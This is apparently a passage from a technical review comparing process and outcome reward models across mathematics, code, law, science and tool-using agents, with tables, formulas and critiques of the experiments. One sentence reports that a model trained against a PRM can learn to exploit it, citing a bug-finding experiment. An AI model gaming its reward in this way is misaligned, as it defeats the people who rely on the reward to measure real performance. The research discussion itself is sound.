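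### Two PRMs choosing among programs

Both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters. For each problem, each PRM picked one program from eight written by a 7B or a 32B Qwen coding model, or from four written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

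| Generator | Benchmark | One program | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| | MBPP+ | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 14.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | 49.0 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval+ | 82.9 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
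| | LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | HumanEval+ | 84.8 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| | MBPP+ | 70.9 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 36.1 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | 54.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

The mathematics PRM leads in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code PRM in two, and they tie in two. On average, the mathematics PRM is ahead by 0.9 points. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, and some of the leads amount to only a few problems. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the mathematics PRM's 3.6-point lead with QwQ is six problems. MBPP+ has 378 problems, so the code PRM's 3.4-point lead there is about 13 problems.

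In the abstract of the version published at AAAI in March 2026, Chen and colleagues call the two PRMs comparable, which is fair. They also say this suggests "robust cross-domain generalization", but one pair of fields is not enough evidence for that claim.

The majority-voting figures need some caution because, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *FunPRM*, programs are free-form text, so majority voting doesn't apply directly to them. One could group programs by their outputs on test inputs, but Chen and colleagues don't explain their method. The mathematics PRM gains an average of 4.7 points over a single program, and the code PRM gains 3.8.

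### Differences between the training sets

For mathematics, Chen and colleagues combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd's data and kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. They then drew 400,000 training examples from the filtered data. For code, a language model wrote reasoning and programs for problems from three public collections, and a language model also labelled the steps. The paper doesn't mention filtering these labels or give the size of the code training set.

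Better labels could therefore have made up for the mathematics PRM's lack of training on code. In another of the group's experiments, with 400,000 examples from each source, the filtered mixture produced a better PRM for mathematics than PRM800K or Math-Shepherd alone, so the choice of data matters even within one field. The paper doesn't report how the PRMs trained on those two sources did on code, which would have shown whether better mathematics labels also lead to better choices among programs.

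The filter itself may have contributed little. PRM800K has 800,000 examples and Math-Shepherd has 445,000 by the paper's count, and the filtered set has about 1.2 million. Unless the procedure also added examples, it removed only a few per cent of the combined examples, whereas the Qwen team's consensus filtering discarded about 60%. If the mathematics labels were better, the main reason may be that PRM800K's human annotators wrote many of them.

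The unknown size of the code set matters too. Chen and colleagues found that a PRM's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat early in training, then jumped, then rose slowly. A small code set might have left the code PRM with too little training after a similar jump.

Another possible explanation is that the base model, Qwen2.5-72B, already had a lot of programming knowledge, so training it to score steps from either field may have been enough. Adding code to the mathematics data might still have helped. Training a third PRM on a mixture of the same total size, with labels of the same quality, would have tested this.

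### What the gradient analysis measures

Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM recognises patterns of reasoning that mathematics and code share. To test this, they compared responses by how strongly each one depends on the individual weights of a reference model. For weight $\theta_i$ and response $s$, they compute

$$A_i(s)=\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

where $F$ is the model's output. The product estimates how much the output would change if the weight were zero. Two responses count as similar if their lists of values point in similar directions. In a model with only two weights, for example, the lists (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of $8/\sqrt{80}\approx0.89$.

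The responses came from the 32B coding model. The similarity score between ordinary responses to mathematics tasks and those to code tasks was 26.75. It was 29.07 when a PRM selected only the mathematics responses, 29.42 when it selected only the code responses, and 30.95 when it selected both. The paper also shows an example in which responses that reconsider earlier steps get higher scores.

This analysis establishes very little. The paper doesn't report how many responses were compared or how much the scores vary by chance. A PRM also tends to select correct responses, which may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, however they are selected. Comparing randomly chosen correct responses would have been a useful control. The analysis also includes no responses from law or history, so it can't show that code is closer to mathematics than those fields are.

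### ThinkPRM on physics and code

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with far less mathematics data. They trained ThinkPRM, a generative PRM, on 1,000 checks written by a reasoning model and filtered for agreement with PRM800K's human labels. The checks cover about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in their PRM800K training set.

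ThinkPRM beat the discriminative PRM by 8 percentage points on the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5 points on 200 LiveCodeBench coding problems. Those leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The physics lead was measured with 32 solutions per question, a number at which the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply.

ThinkPRM's advantage probably comes from the base model's existing ability to reason in writing, as with the generative models of Lee and colleagues. It can't come from more labels or wider coverage, since ThinkPRM had about 1% of the labels and they were all from mathematics. But the discriminative PRM may have been at a disadvantage because Khalifa and colleagues used its score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. The Qwen team found that the minimum or the product of the step scores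 worked better for PRMs trained on human labels.

When the researchers trained ThinkPRM on a larger mathematics set of 65,000 checks, it got better at mathematics but somewhat worse on the other tasks. A developer who wants a PRM for several fields therefore can't count on more mathematics data to replace data from those fields.

The 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also did poorly on LiveCodeBench in this study, even though its training labels had passed the Qwen team's consensus filter. Good mathematics labels are therefore not enough for transfer to code. Size may be a large part of why Chen and colleagues' mathematics PRM succeeded, since it has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model.

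### Form of reasoning or knowledge

A mathematics PRM helps with code but not with law or history, perhaps because code and mathematics both consist of exact steps under explicit rules, while law and history depend on knowing particular facts. Some results fit this explanation. Pisano and Navigli report that the 7B Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has a higher F1 score on MR-Ben in physics (36.4) than in biology (22.8).

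Other results fit less well. On MMLU-Pro, mathematics PRMs helped less in computer science than in business. Pisano and Navigli also cite Molfese and colleagues (2026), who found that leading PRMs have particular trouble with commonsense reasoning. Commonsense questions need no specialist knowledge, so a lack of it can't be the whole problem.

Law doesn't seem to depend only on knowledge either. *ContextPRM* lists law, psychology and philosophy as fields whose training data helped a PRM across many other fields. A PRM that learned only legal facts from law solutions would have improved little elsewhere.

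The difference between the code and law results could also come from the size of the PRMs. The mathematics PRMs that failed in law and history had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the one that did well on code, from Chen and colleagues, had 72 billion. A larger model encodes more knowledge of law and history as well as programming. Testing the larger PRM on the MMLU-Pro law and history solutions would help separate the effect of size from that of subject, but no such test seems to have been published. A clear gain would point to size, while a gain near zero would support the idea that code is closer to mathematics.

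### Tool-using agents

An agent's steps include actions, such as searching a database or moving a file. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts four existing benchmarks into 984 test cases. Each case gives the history of a task and two possible next actions. The model must pick the correct action, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

In one case, a user wants to copy some files to another directory. The wrong action passes full file paths to a copy command that accepts only names in the current directory, while the right action changes the directory first. The mistake is about an explicit rule of the tool rather than a fact about the world, so one might expect a mathematics PRM to do reasonably well.

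The three mathematics models averaged 50.8%, 52.8% and 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Their results also varied widely between benchmarks, with Math-Shepherd scoring 59.3% on one and 33.6% on another. When Li and colleagues used different PRMs to choose among eight attempts by an agent, those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent's results worse.

Training on tool use helped, but the results depended heavily on the training method. Li and colleagues trained three PRMs from a 4B Qwen model, using data from two of the four benchmarks. The next table gives accuracy on all four and on the two not used for training.

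| Model | All four benchmarks (%) | Two unseen benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 49.4 | 64.9 |
| Supervised training, verdict only | 57.1 | 51.6 |
| Supervised training, reasoning and verdict | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning and verdict | 78.6 | 79.0 |

Both kinds of supervised training made the model worse on the unseen benchmarks, while reinforcement learning raised its accuracy there by 14 points. A PRM's failure to transfer may therefore be partly due to its training method. The mathematics PRMs in these comparisons mostly learned by supervised training.

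### Multi-field PRMs as training rewards

*ToolPRMBench* tests 17 models but neither VersaPRM nor ContextPRM, and no published study seems to test either on tool-using agents or as a reward for training another model. Zeng and colleagues did not test VersaPRM in any use beyond search, and *ContextPRM* tests its model only for choosing among finished solutions.

A PRM that chose solutions well could still fail when used to train a model, because the model can learn to exploit it, as happened in the bug-finding experiment by Gan and colleagues.

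Most PRMs for other kinds of task are specialised. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites separate ones for web agents, code security and operations research. The PRM in *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), built for biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, comes closest to a multi-field training reward. Its dataset has 17,818 solutions that combine reasoning with web searches or scientific software, and 86,314 labelled steps.

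Steps are labelled in two stages. First, a step is labelled incorrect if its code fails or runs for more than 300 seconds, or if its search returns nothing. This can penalise good steps, since a sensible search may find nothing. The remaining steps are labelled using rollouts, and a step must reach a minimum success rate to count as correct. A language model also checks the choice of tool, the inputs and the use of the results.

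Zhao and colleagues used the PRM, which has 8 billion parameters, both to choose among solutions and as a reward in reinforcement learning, and report improvements from both. As a reward, it addresses the problem that Dai and colleagues faced with code, where a model learns nothing if all its attempts fail. A common training method compares each attempt with the others on the same question. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the learning signal for attempt $i$ is

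$$\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

When every attempt gets the same reward, the model can't learn which attempts were better. Step scores can still distinguish a failed attempt with one bad step from one with five. They also save time, because some scientific tools take one to five minutes per run, which is too long to use them at every step of training. This is evidence that a PRM covering several sciences can work as a training reward, but it isn't evidence about law or history.

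*PRISM* (2026) tests transfer to code in another way, by training models on mathematics problems with rewards that combine scores from the generative PRM GenPRM-7B with the model's own confidence. These models did better on LiveCodeBench than models trained on confidence alone. For a 3B Qwen model, using only the PRM's scores worked about as well as using the known answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the PRM can judge programs, because GenPRM-7B scored only mathematics during training and the trained models' own skill is what transferred to code.

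## Whether step labels beat final-answer labels across many fields

Producing step labels is the most demanding part of building a PRM for many fields. Final-answer labels take almost no effort, because a program only has to compare each solution's answer with the reference answer. In a paper released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether step labels justify the extra effort. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both PRMs and ORMs under one protocol. Step labels helped the discriminative models in mathematics but not across 14 fields, where the best model by a clear margin was the generative ORM, which learns only from final answers.

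### The comparison in mathematics

Even in mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that step labels gave an advantage only among discriminative models. They used PRM800K's human labels and two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each reward model chose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the smaller discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

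The ORMs in this test learned from labels based on step annotations, not final answers. A solution counted as good only if the annotators had approved every step. Lightman and colleagues, who built PRM800K, report that only 14.2% of its solutions end correctly, so the discriminative ORM probably had about six bad examples for every good one. This imbalance could partly explain its weakness.

### Choosing among 16 solutions in 14 fields

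The group reused VersaPRM's training solutions and step labels for the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro. All four models started from the same 14B reasoning model, and the generative ones wrote ten checks of each solution.

The table gives best-of-16 accuracy in per cent for five generators, averaged over five training runs.

| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
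|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.35 | 61.13 | 60.32 | 65.29 | 59.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.51 | 67.96 | 68.02 | 70.06 | 67.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.54 | 64.93 | 64.88 | 69.96 | 64.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.01 | 61.93 | 61.27 | 64.59 | 62.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.04 | 72.18 | 72.63 | 76.02 | 73.79 |

The generative ORM scores highest with every generator, beating the next-best model by 2.0 to 5.0 points, or about 42 to 104 of the roughly 2,060 questions. It has no notable weakness in any single field.

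Averaged over the five generators, the other three models score almost the same, with 65.5% for the generative PRM, 65.4% for the discriminative PRM and 65.6% for the discriminative ORM. These scores are closer than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the generative PRM "not competitive". That model does fall behind when there are fewer solutions to choose from, averaging 60.9% with four per question, compared with 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM.

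The general pattern held with two 8B base models, one of which had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Changing the learning rate or the size of the LoRA correction moved the PRMs' results by at most 1.5 points, which was not enough to match the generative ORM.

The discriminative PRM chose no better than the discriminative ORM, even though it had almost six labels per solution and the ORM had only one. One reason may be that VersaPRM's step labels follow the reference answer so closely that they add little to an outcome label. A discriminative ORM might therefore have produced most of VersaPRM's gains without a 70B labeller.

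Best-of-N accuracy somewhat favours ORMs because it depends only on whether final answers are correct, which is what ORMs are trained to predict. The contrast with mathematics is also hard to interpret, because the move from PRM800K to MMLU-Pro not only changed the fields but also replaced human step labels with automatic ones and introduced different base models and multiple-choice questions. Human step labels in law might help a PRM as much as they do in mathematics.

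### Science, medical and law exams

The 2026 revision adds three tests outside MMLU-Pro: GPQA-Diamond for science, MedQA for medicine, and LEXam, drawn from 340 law exams. The reward models had no further training and chose among 16 solutions per question. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact scores.

On GPQA-Diamond, the generative ORM did best. On MedQA and LEXam, both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and matched it on solutions by Gemma-2-9B.

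These exams come from different sources than the training questions, so familiarity with MMLU-Pro is less likely to explain the results. The ranking also changes on these exams. In medicine and law, a generative PRM trained on noisy step labels beat a discriminative ORM trained on exact outcome labels. Writing out a check seems to have mattered more in those two fields than the type of label.

The medical and legal results come from only two generators. Lee and colleagues left out the other three because their answers were very poor, even compared with random guessing. But one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered about 69% of MedQA questions correctly in the Med-PRM experiments. A problem with the prompts or with extracting the answers therefore seems a more likely cause of the poor results than a lack of medical knowledge.

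All these tests have known answers. The October 2025 version listed this as a limitation and warned that the results might not carry over to open-ended writing. The revision no longer lists this limitation, although the new tests are also exams.

### False alarms in long solutions

Lee and colleagues offer several reasons why PRMs do badly outside mathematics, starting with the length of the solutions. A PRM has to approve every step of a sound solution, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags a sound solution with $T$ steps is

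$$1-0.95^T .$$

This is 26% for 6 steps and 51% for 14. VersaPRM's training solutions average about six labelled steps, and solutions in the longest test group have between 14 and 162 steps.

The effect on best-of-N is smaller than these figures suggest, because a PRM gives graded scores and best-of-N only compares solutions to the same question. If all 16 solutions have about 14 steps, false alarms lower their scores similarly. Most of the harm comes when a right solution is longer than the wrong ones.

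The paper also states the argument as theorems. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct if all earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. The theorems multiply these probabilities to get the true chance of a right answer, $f$, and the PRM's score, $\hat f$:

$$f=\prod_{t=1}^{T}u_t,\qquad \hat f=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\hat u_t .$$

The error in the logarithm of the score is then a sum of step errors, $\Delta=\sum_t(\log\hat u_t-\log u_t)$. The theorems make these assumptions about the random part of the step errors:

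- Their variance, averaged over the steps, is at least $\sigma^2$.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones have a covariance of at least $-\rho$.
- $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$, so the errors cannot largely cancel out.

Under these conditions, the expected squared error of a discriminative PRM grows at least in proportion to length:

$$\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T .$$

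With $\sigma^2=0.04$ and no correlation, the bound is 0.24 for 6 steps and 0.56 for 14, which correspond to the score typically being off by a factor of about 1.6 and 2.1. For a generative PRM, sampling the written check adds at least $\tau^2$ to the variance per step, so its bound is $(\sigma^2+\tau^2-2k\rho)\,T$.

For an ORM with log-error $\epsilon$, the theorem gives an upper limit that does not contain $T$:

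$$\mathbb E[\epsilon^2]\le\tau_{\text{orm}}^2+\beta_{\text{orm}}^2 .$$

Here $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the ORM's random error, and $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$ is the ORM's average squared bias. The result largely restates the assumption that this bound does not depend on solution length. The proof also doesn't show that the bias stays the same for longer solutions, and a long argument may well be harder to judge as a whole.

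The theorems do not describe the PRMs in the experiments either. The discriminative PRM used minimum aggregation, under which step errors do not add up. If the target is the lowest true step probability, then

$$\Big|\log\min_t\hat u_t-\log\min_t u_t\Big|\le\max_t\big|\log\hat u_t-\log u_t\big| ,$$

so the error is never larger than the worst error on a single step. That worst error does tend to grow with more steps, but slowly. For independent, normally distributed errors, its square grows roughly with the logarithm of $T$. The generative PRM's score was the probability of a "Yes" in its closing verdict, which is not a product of step scores.

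The paper's appendix also reports the discriminative PRM's results with the product of the step scores. Averaged over the five generators, best-of-16 accuracy was 65.2% with the product and 65.4% with the minimum. If errors compounded as badly as the theorem implies, the product should have done clearly worse.

The measured effects of solution length are mixed. When telling right answers from wrong ones, both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as solutions got longer. That test used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so a single low step score was enough to reject a solution. For best-of-16, Lee and colleagues correlated each field's average solution length with its gain over majority voting. The correlations were −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM.

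The paper counts both negative correlations as support for its theory, but the discriminative PRM's −0.058 is practically zero and means that length would explain about 0.3% of the variation between fields. With 14 fields, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's correlation meets that threshold. The length argument therefore has some support for generative PRMs and almost none for discriminative ones, at least when the task is choosing among solutions.

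### Right answers after a wrong step

Another explanation is that PRM training usually treats everything after the first error as wrong, so a PRM may reject a solution in which a mistake is later corrected. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain at least one wrong step but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly on them. Going from 1.5B to 7B base models improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because larger PRMs learn the first-error rule more thoroughly.

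However, the test counted approval as the correct response. All of these solutions have right answers, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The Qwen team used the same 521 solutions but counted it as a success when a PRM found the error, and by that standard a PRM is correct to reject them.

Which standard is better depends on why the answer is right. The PRM should accept a solution that contains an arithmetic error and later corrects it, but reject a medical solution that includes a made-up laboratory result and still reaches the correct diagnosis. ProcessBench's labels don't distinguish solutions that corrected an error from those that reached the right answer by luck or whose errors didn't affect the answer.

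The theorems don't cover this problem because they assume that a right answer means every earlier step was correct. The experiment also covers only mathematics. Lee and colleagues did not repeat it on MMLU-Pro because the step labels there come from a language model, whose mistakes would affect which solutions count as recoveries.

An ORM could do well on these solutions by judging only whether the final answer is correct. As a control, the researchers kept the final step of each solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, especially for the 7B versions, so the ORMs do use the intermediate reasoning. This does not show that they check it for errors, because steps from another solution may not fit the question at all, and a model could detect that mismatch without being able to find a subtle mistake.

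### Flipping labels on purpose

Noise in the step labels is another possible cause. The audit of VersaPRM's labels found that about 75% of solutions were labelled correctly. If each solution had six labelled steps and mistakes were independent, about 5% of the step labels would be wrong.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of label noise by randomly flipping some of PRM800K's human labels. They varied both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label, then tested the PRMs on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM was very sensitive to this noise, while the generative PRM was much more robust.

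The paper suggests that random noise may act as mild regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Consensus filtering is a simpler possible explanation. If the labels were flipped before the filtering, the filter would have removed most checks of the affected solutions because they didn't match the false labels. A discriminative PRM is trained without this filter, so the false labels would have stayed in its training set.

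Random label flips are an imperfect model of a labeller's mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. A labeller that wrongly treats biotin as necessary for breaking down fatty acids will make the same mistake in many solutions, and a PRM can learn it as though it were a fact. If the model that writes a check of the label makes the same error, it would agree with the wrong label, so filtering would not remove it.

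A relabelling experiment gives more direct evidence about the 14 fields. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled VersaPRM's solutions again, and its labels replaced about 60% of the originals. The rest stayed as they were because of a problem reading Gemini's output. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.55% to 66.57%. (These figures come from a separate evaluation and differ slightly from the table above.)

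This experiment changes the labels without adding any fields, so it isolates the effect of the labelling scheme better than most. The gain is about 21 questions and appears only with larger numbers of solutions per question; with two or four, the new labels made no real difference. The relabelled PRM was about 1.2 points ahead of the discriminative ORM but 3.5 points behind the generative ORM. Label noise may therefore obscure a small advantage of step labels, but cleaning up more than half of the noisy labels did not bring the PRM close to the best model.

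### How filtering removes long solutions

The generative PRM was robust to flipped labels in mathematics, so noise alone does not explain its results in the 14 fields. Lee and colleagues instead blame the consensus filtering of its training data. The filter kept a check written by QwQ-32B for training the generative ORM if the check's single verdict matched the outcome label. For the generative PRM, the check's verdicts had to match the step labels at every step up to the first error.

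Long solutions seldom pass the second test. If a check matches each step label 90% of the time, it matches all of them 53% of the time for 6 steps and 23% for 14. Overall, 51.1% of the checks passed for the ORM and 28.0% for the PRM. In engineering, only 13.5% passed for the PRM.

To measure how far filtering shifted the training data, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which can be read here as the average change in length needed to turn one set of solution lengths into another. The distance from the test solutions was 0.20 for the unfiltered training set, 0.53 for the generative ORM's filtered set and 3.08 for the generative PRM's. The PRM's distance was largest in engineering, at 12.7, and only 0.6 in history. In the mathematics experiments, filtering instead brought the generative PRM's training set closer to the test set.

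Fields with a larger shift gained less from the generative PRM, with a correlation of −0.625. This may be nearly the same finding as the earlier correlation with length, since fields with long solutions lose the most training data. Engineering's shift is almost twice the next largest, so that one field could strongly influence the result.

The generative PRM also trained on fewer checks, 94,156 compared with the ORM's 171,780. That is probably not the main reason it fell behind, because the generative models lost little accuracy when trained on one field alone, with far less data.

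Lee and colleagues tried two repairs. One used new labels from Gemini. The other relaxed the filter so that a check had to mark every step correct in a solution with a right answer, but only had to find an error somewhere in a solution with a wrong answer. The last column gives best-of-16 accuracy with the 8B Llama generator.

| Generative model and training data | Checks kept (%) | Distance from test lengths | Accuracy (%) |
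|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, original filter | 28.0 | 3.08 | 64.26 |
| PRM, new labels | 44.0 | 3.27 | 64.84 |
| PRM, relaxed filter | 45.5 | 2.00 | 64.82 |
| ORM | 51.1 | 0.53 | 70.02 |

Both repairs kept many more checks, but neither raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points. The relaxed filter depends almost entirely on the final answer, as the ORM's filter does. It cut the length shift by about a third, but the generative PRM was still more than five points behind. This suggests that the format of the checks is a cause, though the remaining length shift may also contribute.

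### What the generative ORM writes

The generative ORM also examines steps. Its instructions tell it to act as a teacher of the subject and grade the solution by "verifying correctness step by step" before giving one verdict. Unlike the generative PRM, it doesn't have to give a verdict after each step or stop at the first apparent error.

The training example about the falling display case shows the difference. The check covers whether a shopper has a duty to warn a stranger and reaches a doubtful remark in the solution about exceptions to the rule. It then states that common law traditionally imposes no such duty and approves the answer. A generative PRM would have had to mark the remark as correct or incorrect, and "incorrect" would have ended the check.

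The example also shows that the model can solve the question itself and compare answers. The 14B base model is a reasoning model and probably has more knowledge than most of the generators. With ten checks for each of 16 solutions, it gets 160 chances to work on a question. The paper doesn't report how well the base model does when it answers the questions directly and votes on its own answers, so some of the ORM's lead may come from solving problems rather than judging solutions.

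The generative PRM may also learn to treat a missing answer as a sign of an error. Its training input ends at the first wrong step, so faulty solutions are usually cut off before they state an answer, while error-free ones are complete. At test time, every solution is complete, so the model can't use this clue. The experiments don't test how much this affects its performance.

### Tasks that still need step scores

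Final-answer labels are enough for choosing among finished solutions, but not for uses that require locating an error. A lawyer reviewing a ten-step argument, for example, needs to know which step to check, and an ORM's score does not identify it. A generative ORM may mention an error in its written check, but its training does not reward it for locating the error correctly.

Search also requires scores for unfinished solutions, but an ORM learns only from complete ones. VersaPRM improved on majority voting when it guided beam search and tree search. Lee and colleagues did not test any of their models in search or as a reward for training.

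Discriminative ORMs and PRMs score solutions about 114 times as fast as the generative ORM, taking about 0.008 seconds for 16 solutions compared with about 0.9 seconds. But the generative ORM needs fewer solutions to choose from. With the 8B Llama generator, it reached 67.6% with eight solutions per question, while the discriminative PRM reached 64.9% with 16. If generating the solutions takes most of the compute, the generative ORM could use less compute overall.

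The paper recommends discriminative PRMs when solutions are short, step labels are clean and time is limited. It recommends the generative ORM for mixed fields, and either a discriminative or a generative ORM when labels are noisy.

### Training step scores with final-answer labels

A PRM can also learn from final answers. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine both kinds of label in a PRM that allows for recovery. After each step, the model estimates a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability $c_t$ that it repairs a faulty one. The probability $p_t$ that the solution is currently sound is then

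$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,c_t .$$

Suppose the probability is 0.95 after the first step. The second step probably introduces an error, with $b=0.8$ and $c=0$, and the probability drops to 0.19. The third step corrects it, with $b=0.05$ and $c=0.9$, and the probability rises to 0.91. Minimum aggregation would have left the solution's score at 0.19.

The training data combine 20% of PRM800K with three times as many solutions that have only outcome labels. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so their labels don't show solutions recovering from mistakes, and the model has to learn about recovery mainly from final answers. The new PRM did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in beam search and 2.1% better as a reward for reinforcement learning. Its newer base model may account for some of this improvement, and its training data are all mathematics.

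*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without step labels. The PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, and training compares a combination of these estimates with the final-answer label. In early trials, the PRM quickly turned into an ORM when the estimates were combined by taking their maximum, the obvious choice because one error is enough to spoil a solution. The estimate after the last step already covers the whole solution, so the PRM could give meaningless values at earlier steps.

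The group therefore used a weighted average in which higher estimates count for more:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and $\alpha=0.5$, the result is 0.67, between the ordinary average of 0.37 and the maximum of 0.9. Early steps still affect the result, so training has to make their estimates meaningful too. Jia and colleagues report that the method beats earlier PRMs trained only on final answers, at locating errors and under best-of-N.

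Their experiments are also limited to mathematics. The method would be easy to apply to law or medicine, where answer keys are much easier to get than step labels. But it assumes that a solution with a right answer has no errors, and that assumption is less reliable with multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

### ContextPRM and the generative ORM

*ContextPRM* claims the best results so far in choosing among solutions across many fields, but no direct comparison with a generative ORM seems to have been published. Lee and colleagues neither test nor cite ContextPRM. An indirect comparison favours the ORM. With the 8B Llama generator, the generative ORM beat majority voting by 12.4 points over all 14 fields under best-of-16, while ContextPRM gained 6.3 points in the nine distant fields under best-of-N.

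Much of that gap may come from the base models. ContextPRM has 8 billion parameters and started from an ordinary Llama model, while the generative ORM started from a 14B reasoning model. A discriminative PRM built on the same 14B model gained 7.3 points with VersaPRM's labels. Training ContextPRM from the 14B model on the same solutions would show whether its labels and shorter input can make up for the lack of a written check.
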